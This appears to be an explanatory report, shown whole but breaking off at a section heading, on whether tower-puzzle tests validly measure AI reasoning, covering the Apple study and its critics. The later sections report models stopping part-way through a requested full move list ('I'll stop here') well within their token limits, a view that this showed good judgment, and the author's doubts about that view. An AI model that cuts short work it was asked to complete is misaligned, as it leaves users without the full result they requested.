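# Construct validity of puzzle-based evaluations of AI reasoning and planning

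## Tower puzzles, reasoning models and construct validity

In tower puzzles, a player moves pieces one at a time between pegs to match a goal arrangement. The two best known are the Tower of Hanoi, a nineteenth-century mathematical recreation, and the Tower of London, a clinical test that the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice published in 1982. Psychologists use both to measure planning, which here means working out a sequence of moves and its consequences before making them. AI researchers now give such puzzles to language models, the programs behind chatbots, and make them larger until the models answer incorrectly. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that the success rate of models from early 2025 fell to near zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and took this as evidence of a limit on the models' reasoning.

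Researchers disagree about what a model's failure on a bigger puzzle measures. Some hold that it shows a limit in reasoning, while others attribute it to the test, for instance to its format or scoring. Neuropsychologists have debated for even longer whether tower tasks isolate planning even in people.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas posed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in 1883, together with a legend about a tower of 64 golden disks. The puzzle has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start stacked on one peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, but can move only one disk at a time, take only the top disk of a stack, and never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

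The minimum number of moves follows from looking at the largest disk. It can move only when nothing lies on top of it and its destination peg is empty, so at that moment the other N − 1 disks must all be on the remaining peg. Getting them there is itself a Tower of Hanoi with N − 1 disks. The largest disk then moves once, and the N − 1 smaller disks have to make a second journey to land on top of it. If M(N) stands for the minimum number of moves, then

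M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1.

One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. In general, N disks take M(N) = 2^N − 1 moves. Substitution confirms this, because if N − 1 disks need 2^(N−1) − 1 moves, then N disks need 2 × (2^(N−1) − 1) + 1, which equals 2^N − 1. No shorter solution exists, because every solution has to move the smaller stack twice and the largest disk at least once. This method, which reduces a problem to smaller copies of itself, is called recursion. According to *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026), 2^N − 1 is also the greatest distance between any two legal arrangements of the disks, so no other problem on the three-peg puzzle needs more moves than transferring a full stack from one peg to another.

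For three disks, the solution has seven moves. In the table, disk 1 is the smallest, the stack starts on peg A, and the goal is peg C. The last three columns list the disks on each peg after the move, from bottom to top.

| Move | Disk | From | To | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | C | 3, 2 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | A | B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | C | B | 3 | 2, 1 | – |
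| 4 | 3 | A | C | – | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | B | A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | B | C | 1 | – | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | A | C | – | – | 3, 2, 1 |

Moves 1 to 3 put the two smaller disks on the spare peg, move 4 takes the largest to the target peg, and moves 5 to 7 put the smaller disks on top of it. Move 3 looks like a step backwards because it takes disk 1 off the peg where it has to finish. Psychologists call this a goal-subgoal conflict, in which the player must move a piece away from its final place to solve the puzzle.

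The solution is also regular. Disk 1 moves four times, disk 2 twice and disk 3 once. In general, the k-th smallest of N disks moves 2^(N−k) times, and there is only one shortest solution for any number of disks, as *Fibonacci-like sequences for variants of the tower of Hanoi* (2022) sets out. The smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn and travels round the pegs in one direction (A, C, B, A and so on when N is odd, the reverse when N is even). On every even-numbered turn, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A player who knows these two facts can finish a tower of any height without looking ahead. Such a player has a strategy, meaning a rule or procedure for picking the next move, and a strategy may or may not involve planning.

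Each added disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves in the solution, but the procedure for producing them does not get longer. Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. At one move a second, the legend's 64 disks would take about 585 billion years.

### The Tower of London

The Tower of London has three balls of different colours and three rods of different heights, which hold at most one, two and three balls. The player has to turn a given start arrangement into a given goal arrangement. The instructions to patients in *Differential Patterns of Planning Impairments in Parkinson's Disease* allowed them to move only one ball at a time, forbade moving a ball with another on top of it, and specified how many balls each rod could hold. The screen displayed the minimum number of moves, and patients were told to use no more than that.

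Brancaccio, de Chiusole and colleagues (2025), in *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning*, count 36 possible states. Three beads fit on the pegs in six spatial patterns (3-0-0, 2-1-0, 2-0-1, 1-2-0, 1-1-1 and 0-2-1, listing the tallest peg first). The three colours can fill each pattern in six orders, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 states. Any state can be the start and any other the goal, so there are 36 × 35 = 1,260 different problems.

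Unlike the standard Tower of Hanoi transfer, a Tower of London problem can have more than one shortest solution. Suppose the tall peg holds a green bead with a red one on top, the middle peg holds a blue bead, and the goal is the same arrangement with red and green swapped. Red and green must each leave the tall peg and come back, so the minimum is four moves. Red can move to the short peg and green onto blue, or red can move onto blue and green to the short peg. In both cases, red then returns to the tall peg, followed by green.

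Test sets are small. The one in *Virtual Reality Training of Social Skills in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* had 12 problems. Two required at least two moves, two required three, four required four and four required five. Scoring was all-or-nothing. Participants earned one point for solving a problem in the stated number of moves and zero otherwise, so one wrong move made the whole solution wrong.

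Brancaccio and colleagues describe both the test and its analysis in terms of a problem space, an idea from the cognitive scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. A problem space consists of every state a puzzle can be in and the moves between them. Hinz (2011), in *Graph Theory of Tower Tasks*, treats it as a graph, with a point for every state and a line for every move. The minimum number of moves for a problem is then the distance between two points, and an investigator can trace a person's moves on the graph to see where they left the shortest path. The Tower of Hanoi with N disks has 3^N states, because each disk can be on any of three pegs and the size rule fixes the order within a peg. Three disks have 27 states, of which the shortest solution visits eight, and ten disks have 59,049, of which it visits 1,024. An examiner makes a Tower of London problem harder by choosing a different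 start or goal within the same problem space, whereas the experiments on language models add disks, which enlarges the space and lengthens the solution.

### A language model as the player

A language model generates text one token at a time, basing each token on those before it. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, and it has to hold the puzzle's instructions, the model's working and its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Shojaee and colleagues gave the Claude and DeepSeek models in their study up to 64,000 tokens for each attempt.

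In such an experiment, the researcher states the rules in words, the model writes a list of moves, and a separate program replays the list and checks it. Patients at a touch screen see the new arrangement after every move, while a model that writes the full list in one go has to derive each arrangement from the text it has already produced.

The scoring also differs. Brancaccio and colleagues count a Tower of London problem as solved only if the player reaches the goal in the minimum number of moves. Shojaee and colleagues accepted any Tower of Hanoi solution, however long, if every move was legal and the disks ended up in the right place. "Accuracy" therefore means different things in the two literatures, and their percentages are not directly comparable.

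### What makes a score a measure of something

Planning and reasoning are constructs, abilities that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of it. The paper addressed a problem with older ways of checking a test, which needed a separate standard to compare scores with. An employer can compare aptitude scores with later job performance, but psychologists have no perfect measure of anxiety or planning to compare a test with.

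Cronbach and Meehl proposed placing a construct in a "nomological network", a set of stated laws that connect it to other constructs and, somewhere, to observable behaviour. If a tower puzzle measures planning ability, the network will imply that certain groups do worse on it, and that certain other tests agree with it while others do not. Each prediction that comes true supports this interpretation of the puzzle rather than the puzzle itself, since in their words "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

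Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service broadened construct validity in 1989 into a general theory of what people may conclude from scores and do with them. His 1995 restatement, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a score, including its social consequences. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity more narrowly, calling a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, research should focus on how the attribute produces the score, and much less on how the attribute relates to other attributes.

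The choice between these accounts matters more for machines than for people. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the causal account demands too much at present, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Research into the internal workings of models has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Freiesleben therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network, and proposes starting from the one psychologists have already built for human abilities. That network treats reasoning as a broad ability tied to processing speed and working memory (the limited store that holds and updates information during a task), and multistep planning problems as one of several narrow kinds of reasoning task. Freiesleben concedes that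 the human network may not carry over to a system built so differently. This is a large concession, because if the abilities of models are not related to one another as they are in people, a tower score that is a fair measure of planning in a patient could reflect something else in a model.

### Two ways for a test to go wrong

Messick names two threats to construct validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out important parts of the construct. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where the scores also reflect something outside the construct.

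A school arithmetic test made up of long word problems can reflect things other than arithmetic skill, and it can leave parts of arithmetic untested. A pupil who calculates well but reads poorly will get a low mark, and a teacher who takes the mark as a measure of arithmetic will misjudge that pupil. Reading is a confound here, meaning something other than the construct that raises or lowers the score. The teacher can find out how much reading matters by setting the same sums in plain figures. Confounds can also raise marks, as when a pupil has seen the questions before. If all the problems call for addition, even a perfect mark doesn't show whether the pupil can divide.

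Any test of a high-level ability also draws on other abilities, a problem known as task impurity. To solve a tower puzzle, a player has to understand the rules and keep track of the pieces. The player also needs execution, the ability to carry out a known procedure or plan step by step without error. A language model must also write its moves in the format the checking program expects. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare language models, and found the same problem across AI testing. Of these benchmarks, 21.1% required a specific output format that can itself be hard for a model. Only 53.4% of the articles introducing the benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity.

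Whether an extra ability counts as a confound depends on how the tester defines the construct, and Messick calls the matter "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but a proper part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers named "mathematical power". Similarly, in a tower puzzle, a slip at move 600 is noise if reasoning means finding the right procedure, but a meaningful result if reasoning includes following a procedure reliably to the end. People who don't first define reasoning can therefore agree on every number in an experiment and still disagree about what it measured.

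### Kinds of evidence

Convergent evidence is agreement with other tests of the same construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example that if several mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the rest. Discriminant evidence is weak agreement with tests of other constructs. Convergent evidence proves little without it, since two planning tests might agree only because both depend on careful reading. Cronbach and Meehl cite an early case involving planning, in which Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on a maze test but showed no impairment on conventional verbal tests. Porteus argued from this that the maze was the better measure of "planfulness".

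Correlations can also put rough bounds on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the construct. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. The square of the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does call for some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant. The two correlations therefore narrow the relevant share only to between 36% and 84%.

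A valid score should also predict behaviour outside the test, and correct predictions about very different behaviours are stronger evidence of validity than correct predictions about near-copies of the test. Coaching offers a related check. If practice improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, that is some evidence that the test measures intellectual functioning, but the evidence is weak if only the score improves. The same check applies to a model that has trained on tower puzzles.

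Investigators can also study how the test-taker arrives at the answer. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching people as they work through a test, Messick thinks direct study of the processes behind responses may be the most illuminating evidence, and Borsboom and colleagues treat those processes as central to validation. Brancaccio and colleagues compared two mathematical models of players' move sequences in a tower task and found an age difference that a count of solved problems would not have shown. A model in which the player plans the whole solution before the first move fitted people aged 14 and over better, while one in which planning continues between moves fitted children aged four to eight better.

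### Why a failure is hard to interpret

A solver fails a tower puzzle if any one of the abilities it requires fails. Suppose there are four: understanding the rules, working out the moves, keeping track of the pieces and writing each move down correctly. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance of a solution is the product of the four separate chances. A solver with a 90% chance on each will solve about 66% of puzzles, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66. A solver who is perfect on three and has a 66% chance on the fourth gets the same score, so the score cannot be used to tell which ability is weak. In practice the abilities are not independent, because a solver who has lost track of the pieces will also choose worse moves, but the score is still ambiguous.

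In the extreme case, a score of zero, only one component needs to have failed completely, and the solver may have any level of skill on the other three. This makes accuracy collapse, the fall of a model's success rate to near zero beyond some puzzle size, hard to interpret as a measure of reasoning in particular. A success is more informative, because every ability required by the solver's method must have been good enough, but it does not show which method the solver used. The solver may have planned, remembered the solution, or followed the rule about the smallest disk.

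When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl write, "any link in the chain" of inference may be wrong. They list three possible explanations for a negative result: the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be mistaken, or the experiment may have failed to test the prediction properly. If a specific procedural fault makes the third a reasonable possibility, they advise running an adequate study before reporting anything.

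Adding disks makes it harder to separate the skills that a tower puzzle tests. Going from five disks to ten doubles the pieces to track and multiplies the moves by 33, and the text a model has to write grows by a similar factor. The rules and the recursive procedure stay the same. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the subsidiary skills separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting error is not mistaken for a failure at the task. For a tower puzzle, that could mean asking the model for only the next move from a given arrangement, or having a program keep track of the disks while the model chooses the moves.

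## The view that puzzle failures show a limit in reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published their study in June 2025 and revised it that November, adding replies to critics. They argue that puzzles reveal the limits of a model's reasoning better than the usual tests.

### Why puzzles instead of mathematics

Developers usually demonstrate reasoning models on competition mathematics. Shojaee and colleagues first compared reasoning models with standard versions of the same models on these problems, giving both the same total number of tokens across repeated attempts. The two did about equally well on MATH-500, a widely used problem set. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exam.

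This pattern has two possible explanations. Reasoning may help more on harder problems, or the older problems may have leaked into the training data, which would have helped the standard models keep up. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was no harder, yet the models did worse on it. That points towards leakage, but a fixed set of exam questions is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

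With a puzzle, an experimenter can raise the difficulty one piece at a time while the rules stay the same. The prompt contains everything the solver needs to know, and a program can check each move, including those in the reasoning before the final answer. The Apple team also chose puzzles to avoid leaked test questions. This advantage is doubtful for the Tower of Hanoi, since they acknowledge that standard solutions to their puzzles are probably in the training data.

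### The puzzles and the procedure

The study used four puzzles, whose solutions lengthen at very different rates.

| Puzzle | Task | Size N | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg | Disks | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty cell, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)^2 − 1 |
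| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Actor-agent pairs | Roughly proportional to N |
| Blocks World | Rearrange two stacks of lettered blocks into one interleaved stack | Blocks | Roughly proportional to N |

Increasing N from 3 to 8 raises the minimum number of moves from 7 to 255 in the Tower of Hanoi, but only from 15 to 80 in Checker Jumping.

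Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They chose these models because their reasoning text could be inspected, unlike that of OpenAI's models. Where only the final result mattered, they also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

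Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek were limited to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The prompt stated the rules and gave a small worked example. It also told the model to write out the complete list of moves for every solution it considered while reasoning, which uses up tokens quickly in Tower of Hanoi puzzles with many disks. A simulator checked the final list, and a single illegal move failed the attempt. The researchers analysed only responses in the requested format, so malformed answers should not have lowered the scores. With 25 attempts, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is too large to locate a threshold exactly but easily small enough to distinguish near-perfect performance from complete failure.

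### Three regimes and a collapse

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, so reasoning had only raised the puzzle size at which the models failed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven and eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 still succeeded in 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts, but its accuracy had collapsed by nine disks.

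The models failed at other puzzles that needed far fewer moves, 24 for Checker Jumping and only 11 for River Crossing, even though they solved more than half of the towers that needed about 100. The number of moves therefore cannot fully explain the failures. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of the other puzzles in training, and for this reason they advise against comparing difficulty across puzzles.

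They also checked the candidate solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote down while reasoning. On towers of up to four disks, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on to produce wrong ones. With five to seven disks, the candidates improved slightly as the reasoning went on. With eight or more, hardly any were correct at any stage. This rules out one trivial explanation of the collapse, that the model found the right list of moves but miscopied it into its answer.

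### Shorter reasoning on harder puzzles

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning tokens. The most surprising result is that they began to write fewer near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although most attempts were well below the token limit. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the models had failed only for lack of tokens, they should have run up to the limit. Shojaee and colleagues see this drop as evidence of a "fundamental scaling limitation in the thinking capabilities of current reasoning models".

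Later work offers a less fundamental explanation, at least for some models. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks. They used a panel of language models to sort the failures into real attempts that went wrong and cases where the model broke off, stating that the task was too long for it. Breaking off accounted for 73.4% of the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% of those of DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models at the centre of the Apple study. On the hardest problems, both broke off almost every time. The researchers considered every problem to be well within the models' token limits.

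Igbinedion and colleagues then trained a model further on successful reasoning that contained no such statements. This reduced the behaviour by more than half and improved accuracy more than training on all the correct solutions did. At least part of the apparent limit was therefore a behaviour that a little training could change. But they also found that it does not explain everything. Incorrect attempts with such statements were longer on average than those without, so breaking off does not easily explain the shorter reasoning that the Apple team saw. The behaviour was also much rarer in newer models, accounting for 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures and 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. These models mostly failed by attempting the puzzles and getting the moves wrong.

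### From the collapse to a limit on reasoning

The argument from these results to a limit on reasoning has five steps:

1. A puzzle has the same rules and the same solution procedure at every size. A solver that has learned the procedure can apply it to a larger puzzle, given enough room to write.
2. The models solve small puzzles almost every time and large ones almost never, so what they have learned does not extend to larger sizes.
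3. Lack of room is not the cause, because the models failed well below the token limit and their reasoning became shorter.
4. Difficulty in finding the method is not the cause either, because adding the algorithm to the prompt left the collapse at about the same size.
5. The pattern appears in four puzzles with different rules, so it is not a quirk of one of them.

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

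The argument depends mostly on its second step. A solver with a sound general procedure and a small chance of error on each move would also succeed on short puzzles and fail on long ones. The Apple team answers that the first wrong move usually comes early in the solution, and that removing randomness from the model's choice of words did not prevent the collapse.

The fourth step can support either side. If knowing the method makes no difference, the weakness may lie in execution, which many people would not call a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues would, since they define the reasoning they want to assess as the ability to "understand problems, explore solution spaces, and execute logical steps". For the same reason, they did not let the models solve the puzzles by writing code. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand because the teacher,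 who already knows the answer, wants to see whether they understand.

As for the fifth step, the four puzzles have different rules, but they all require a long, flawless list of moves, so agreement among them could come from that shared format as easily as from reasoning.

The paper lists three limitations. The puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning and leave out problems that depend on knowledge of the world. Most of the models were accessible only through their developers' interfaces, so the researchers could not examine their inner workings. Checking every step works only where each step is plainly right or wrong, which is rarely true of less structured problems. The first limitation is in tension with the paper's conclusion that there may be "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

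### Should a machine get credit for failing like a person?

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and long-standing critic of claims about neural networks, grants in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and he calls this a weakness in the Apple paper's argument. He replies that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes. A first-year student could write a program that solves the puzzle perfectly, and Herbert Simon solved it with AI in 1957. Marcus adds that people often fail for lack of memory, which does not explain failure in a machine with gigabytes of it. He wants artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, to combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine.

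This is a good argument about what we should expect of a machine. A calculator that gets one sum in a hundred wrong is a bad calculator, whatever the cause. But because the argument applies whatever the cause, it does not help identify why a model fails. It would be just as strong if every failure on the Tower of Hanoi were a slip in execution.

Marcus explains these failures with an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise well within the range of their training examples and break down outside it. On this account, a model can solve a puzzle with six disks because its training covered similar cases, and fails with eight because it never learned the general rule. He also sees support for this outside puzzles, for instance in work by Tal Linzen of New York University, where models handled small artificial grammars and short strings but lost accuracy quickly as the grammars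 and strings grew.

Marcus's follow-up, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, answers the objection that the models ran out of room for their output. He accepts this for the tallest towers, but points out that the 255 moves for eight disks fit easily. He also accepts that bigger models may do better, but complains that nobody can predict the height at which a given model will fail, or tell whether an improvement comes from a better model or from training on that problem. The complaint is reasonable, but it makes his account hard to refute with towers alone, because he can attribute any success on a taller tower to training on towers. Unfamiliar puzzles would be a fairer test.

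In a message that Marcus quotes, Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's two lead authors, argues that the models' written thoughts reveal a process that is not "logical and intelligent". Mirzadeh denies arguing that models lack intelligence because they have limits and people do not.

### Plausible reasoning and sound plans

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has questioned for several years whether a model's written thoughts reveal its process at all. According to Marcus's summary of this work, the reasoning text does not always match what the model does, text that looks correct can precede a wrong answer, and people are too ready to call that text thinking. A convincing written plan is therefore poor evidence of a sound plan, and someone has to check the actual moves.

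Marcus also says that Kambhampati was perhaps the first to show the kind of failure described in Apple's paper in a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. Shojaee and colleagues, however, cite a study of o1 that Kambhampati co-wrote for its finding that o1 did much better than earlier models. Both findings can be true, since a model can improve greatly and still fail on longer problems.

Kambhampati's conclusion is milder than Marcus's. In another message that Marcus quotes, Kambhampati describes reasoning models as learning to "approximate the unfolding of an algorithm over increasing inference lengths". They don't reliably learn any single algorithm, but he doesn't consider this a "complete deal killer" for using them. His description fits the tower results, because an approximation that works for 31 moves may be useless by move 255.

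The Apple paper also faces a difficulty if the reasoning text is an unreliable record of what a model does. The length of the text is then a doubtful measure of effort, and the wrong solutions in it are weak evidence about whether the underlying process is logical. The accuracy results are unaffected because they depend only on the final moves.

### Results on newer models

The collapse also appears in models newer than those of early 2025. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine puzzles to six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They kept three of Apple's puzzles and added Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph colouring, measuring water with two jugs, sums with letters in place of digits, and Boolean satisfiability, in which the solver must make a set of logical conditions true at once. Average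 accuracy was high at the lowest of five or six difficulty levels and fell most steeply between the third and the fourth.

On the Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved the first two levels. At the fourth, all but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed completely. The paper does not give the number of disks at each level, so its results cannot be compared directly with Apple's at seven or eight disks. It also defines collapse broadly, to include any answer that was incomplete or that the checking program could not read.

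The differences between puzzles are more informative. GPT-5 Pro collapsed on the tower but had the best overall record, with about 80% of its solutions correct, and it solved satisfiability problems up to the sixth level. DeepSeek V3.2 solved harder versions of the tower and was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level, yet it collapsed early on several other puzzles. If one general limit on reasoning caused all these failures, the models should rank in roughly the same order on every puzzle, and they do not. Utsho and colleagues conclude that these models' reasoning ability depends on the structure of the task. This fits Marcus's picture of patchy generalisation better than it fits a single general limit.

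They also take the suddenness of the decline as a sign of pattern matching, assuming that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually. But they estimate the chance of solving a puzzle as p^L, where p is the chance of getting one step right and L is the number of steps. Because L doubles with each added disk, this formula produces a sudden collapse even if p never changes.

Other recent studies report disk counts but change the task. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) used ten disks with shuffled labels, asked for only the first part of the solution, and attributed the fall in accuracy to small random errors that accumulate. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini then got any given move wrong at most 8% of the time on towers of up to 12 disks. They also had models look several moves ahead and settled disputed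 moves by a vote among repeated answers. With this help, GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a 20-disk tower into single moves and took votes on each. In these experiments a program does part of the work, so they show only what a model can contribute to a long solution with that help.

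Igbinedion and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on the puzzle size at which models fail when they have to write out the whole solution themselves. Every model they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, failed on some towers of 12 disks or fewer. Those models date from 2025, and the companies have since released stronger ones, so 12 disks may not be the current limit.

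## The view that the failures come from the test

Critics of the Apple study mostly accept its numbers but dispute that a wrong list of moves shows a limit on reasoning. Psychologists are familiar with this kind of dispute because infants and animals can also fail tests for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists use a distinction introduced by the linguist Noam Chomsky between competence, what a system knows or can do, and performance, what it does under particular conditions. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". One who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses knows the grammar but runs out of working memory. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply the same distinction to the failures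 of machines.

Researchers could use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse any failure, so it needs a test. The usual one is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the failure remains. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists staged puppet shows that infants only had to watch, the infants looked longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expect things to fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. The failure remained, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

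Firestone also discusses nine image-recognition networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Neither blurred vision nor a restricted choice of answers could explain the difference between the networks and people, so Firestone accepts it as real.

### Auxiliary task demands

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) studies auxiliary task demands, which are confounds that make a test harder to pass, such as word problems in an arithmetic test. Removing the word problems makes the test a purer measure of arithmetic, whereas using smaller numbers would only make it easier.

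The researchers gave 13 openly available models four kinds of task, each in a more and a less demanding version. For two of the tasks, the more demanding version required the models to write the answer, while in the less demanding one the researchers compared the probabilities that the models assigned to a fixed set of answers. For the other two, the more demanding version asked the models a question about language, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, while in the less demanding one the researchers read the models' probabilities for the text directly. Scores were generally lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models. A statistical test confirmed this link with size for every task except a set of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. The researchers also followed one model through its training, and on the two tasks they checked,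 its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding version.

These models were small even for 2024, and none was a reasoning model, so we can't infer anything about tower puzzles from the size of the gap. The pattern does suggest that if auxiliary demands cause the failures on towers, those demands should affect stronger models less. Newer models break off less often, which fits this prediction, but they still get moves wrong, and the critics need a different explanation for that.

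Hu and Frank admit that their notion of a task demand is informal. As with any confound, whether a demand counts as auxiliary depends on how the tester defines the ability being tested.

### Lawsen's comment and its status

The best-known reply to Apple's paper appeared within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the collapse comes from the design of the experiments. Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supplied the main idea and ran the tests, and the language model Claude Opus did most of the writing.

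The comment was apparently a joke. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lawsen called it a joke full of errors and found its spread "kind of scary". *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes Lawsen's account that the "obvious satire" turned out to look just like papers that people submit in earnest. Shin (2025) had discussed the comment in a journal club as genuine research and published a correction.

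One of the errors affected the main argument, which, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Research* (2025), was originally that Apple had only shown that models cannot write more tokens than their limits allow. In the corrected version, the tallest tower whose solution fits into 64,000 tokens has 12 or 13 disks, well above the seven or eight at which the models began to fail. Lawsen concludes instead that the models stopped before the token limit forced them to.

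In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus treats the hoax as a sign that the critics have no real answer. But Kellogg and Shin both think the comment raised legitimate problems, and it was right at least that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Readers can check the comment's arguments whatever Lawsen intended, but they have to take the results of its experiment on trust, so his intentions matter more there.

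### Answers that stop early

Lawsen quotes a model's answer from another user's attempt to repeat the Tower of Hanoi experiment: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A checking program gives this answer the same zero as a list full of illegal moves. Lawsen objects that this scoring treats a model that declines to write out a solution as if it could not find one.

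Igbinedion and colleagues found that this caused most failures of the two reasoning models at the centre of the Apple study. The joke paper was largely right on this point about the models Apple tested.

Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a more careful version of the argument in a post that The Decoder summarises. The Apple team called the shorter reasoning on the largest puzzles a fundamental limitation, but Chan takes it as "evidence of good judgment on the part of the models". Few people would write out a thousand moves by hand if they could avoid it. The Apple study did not test any people, so it cannot show whether this behaviour is peculiar to machines. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a general bias in comparisons between people and machines, in which critics score machines against an inflated idea of what people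 can do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner named this bias "anthropofabulation".

Still, "good judgment" is generous. The prompt asked for the complete list, and by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens a move, the 255 moves for eight disks use only about 4% of the limit. Lawsen concedes that the models may misjudge how much they can write. It is also unclear what "choosing" means here, because a model's stated reason for stopping is itself generated text, and training may have made such a sentence likely after many similar lines.

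Making the model continue is a better way to tell unwillingness from inability. The extra training by Igbinedion and colleagues came close to this, and the gain in accuracy suggests that the model had been able to solve some of the puzzles it abandoned.

### A program instead of a list

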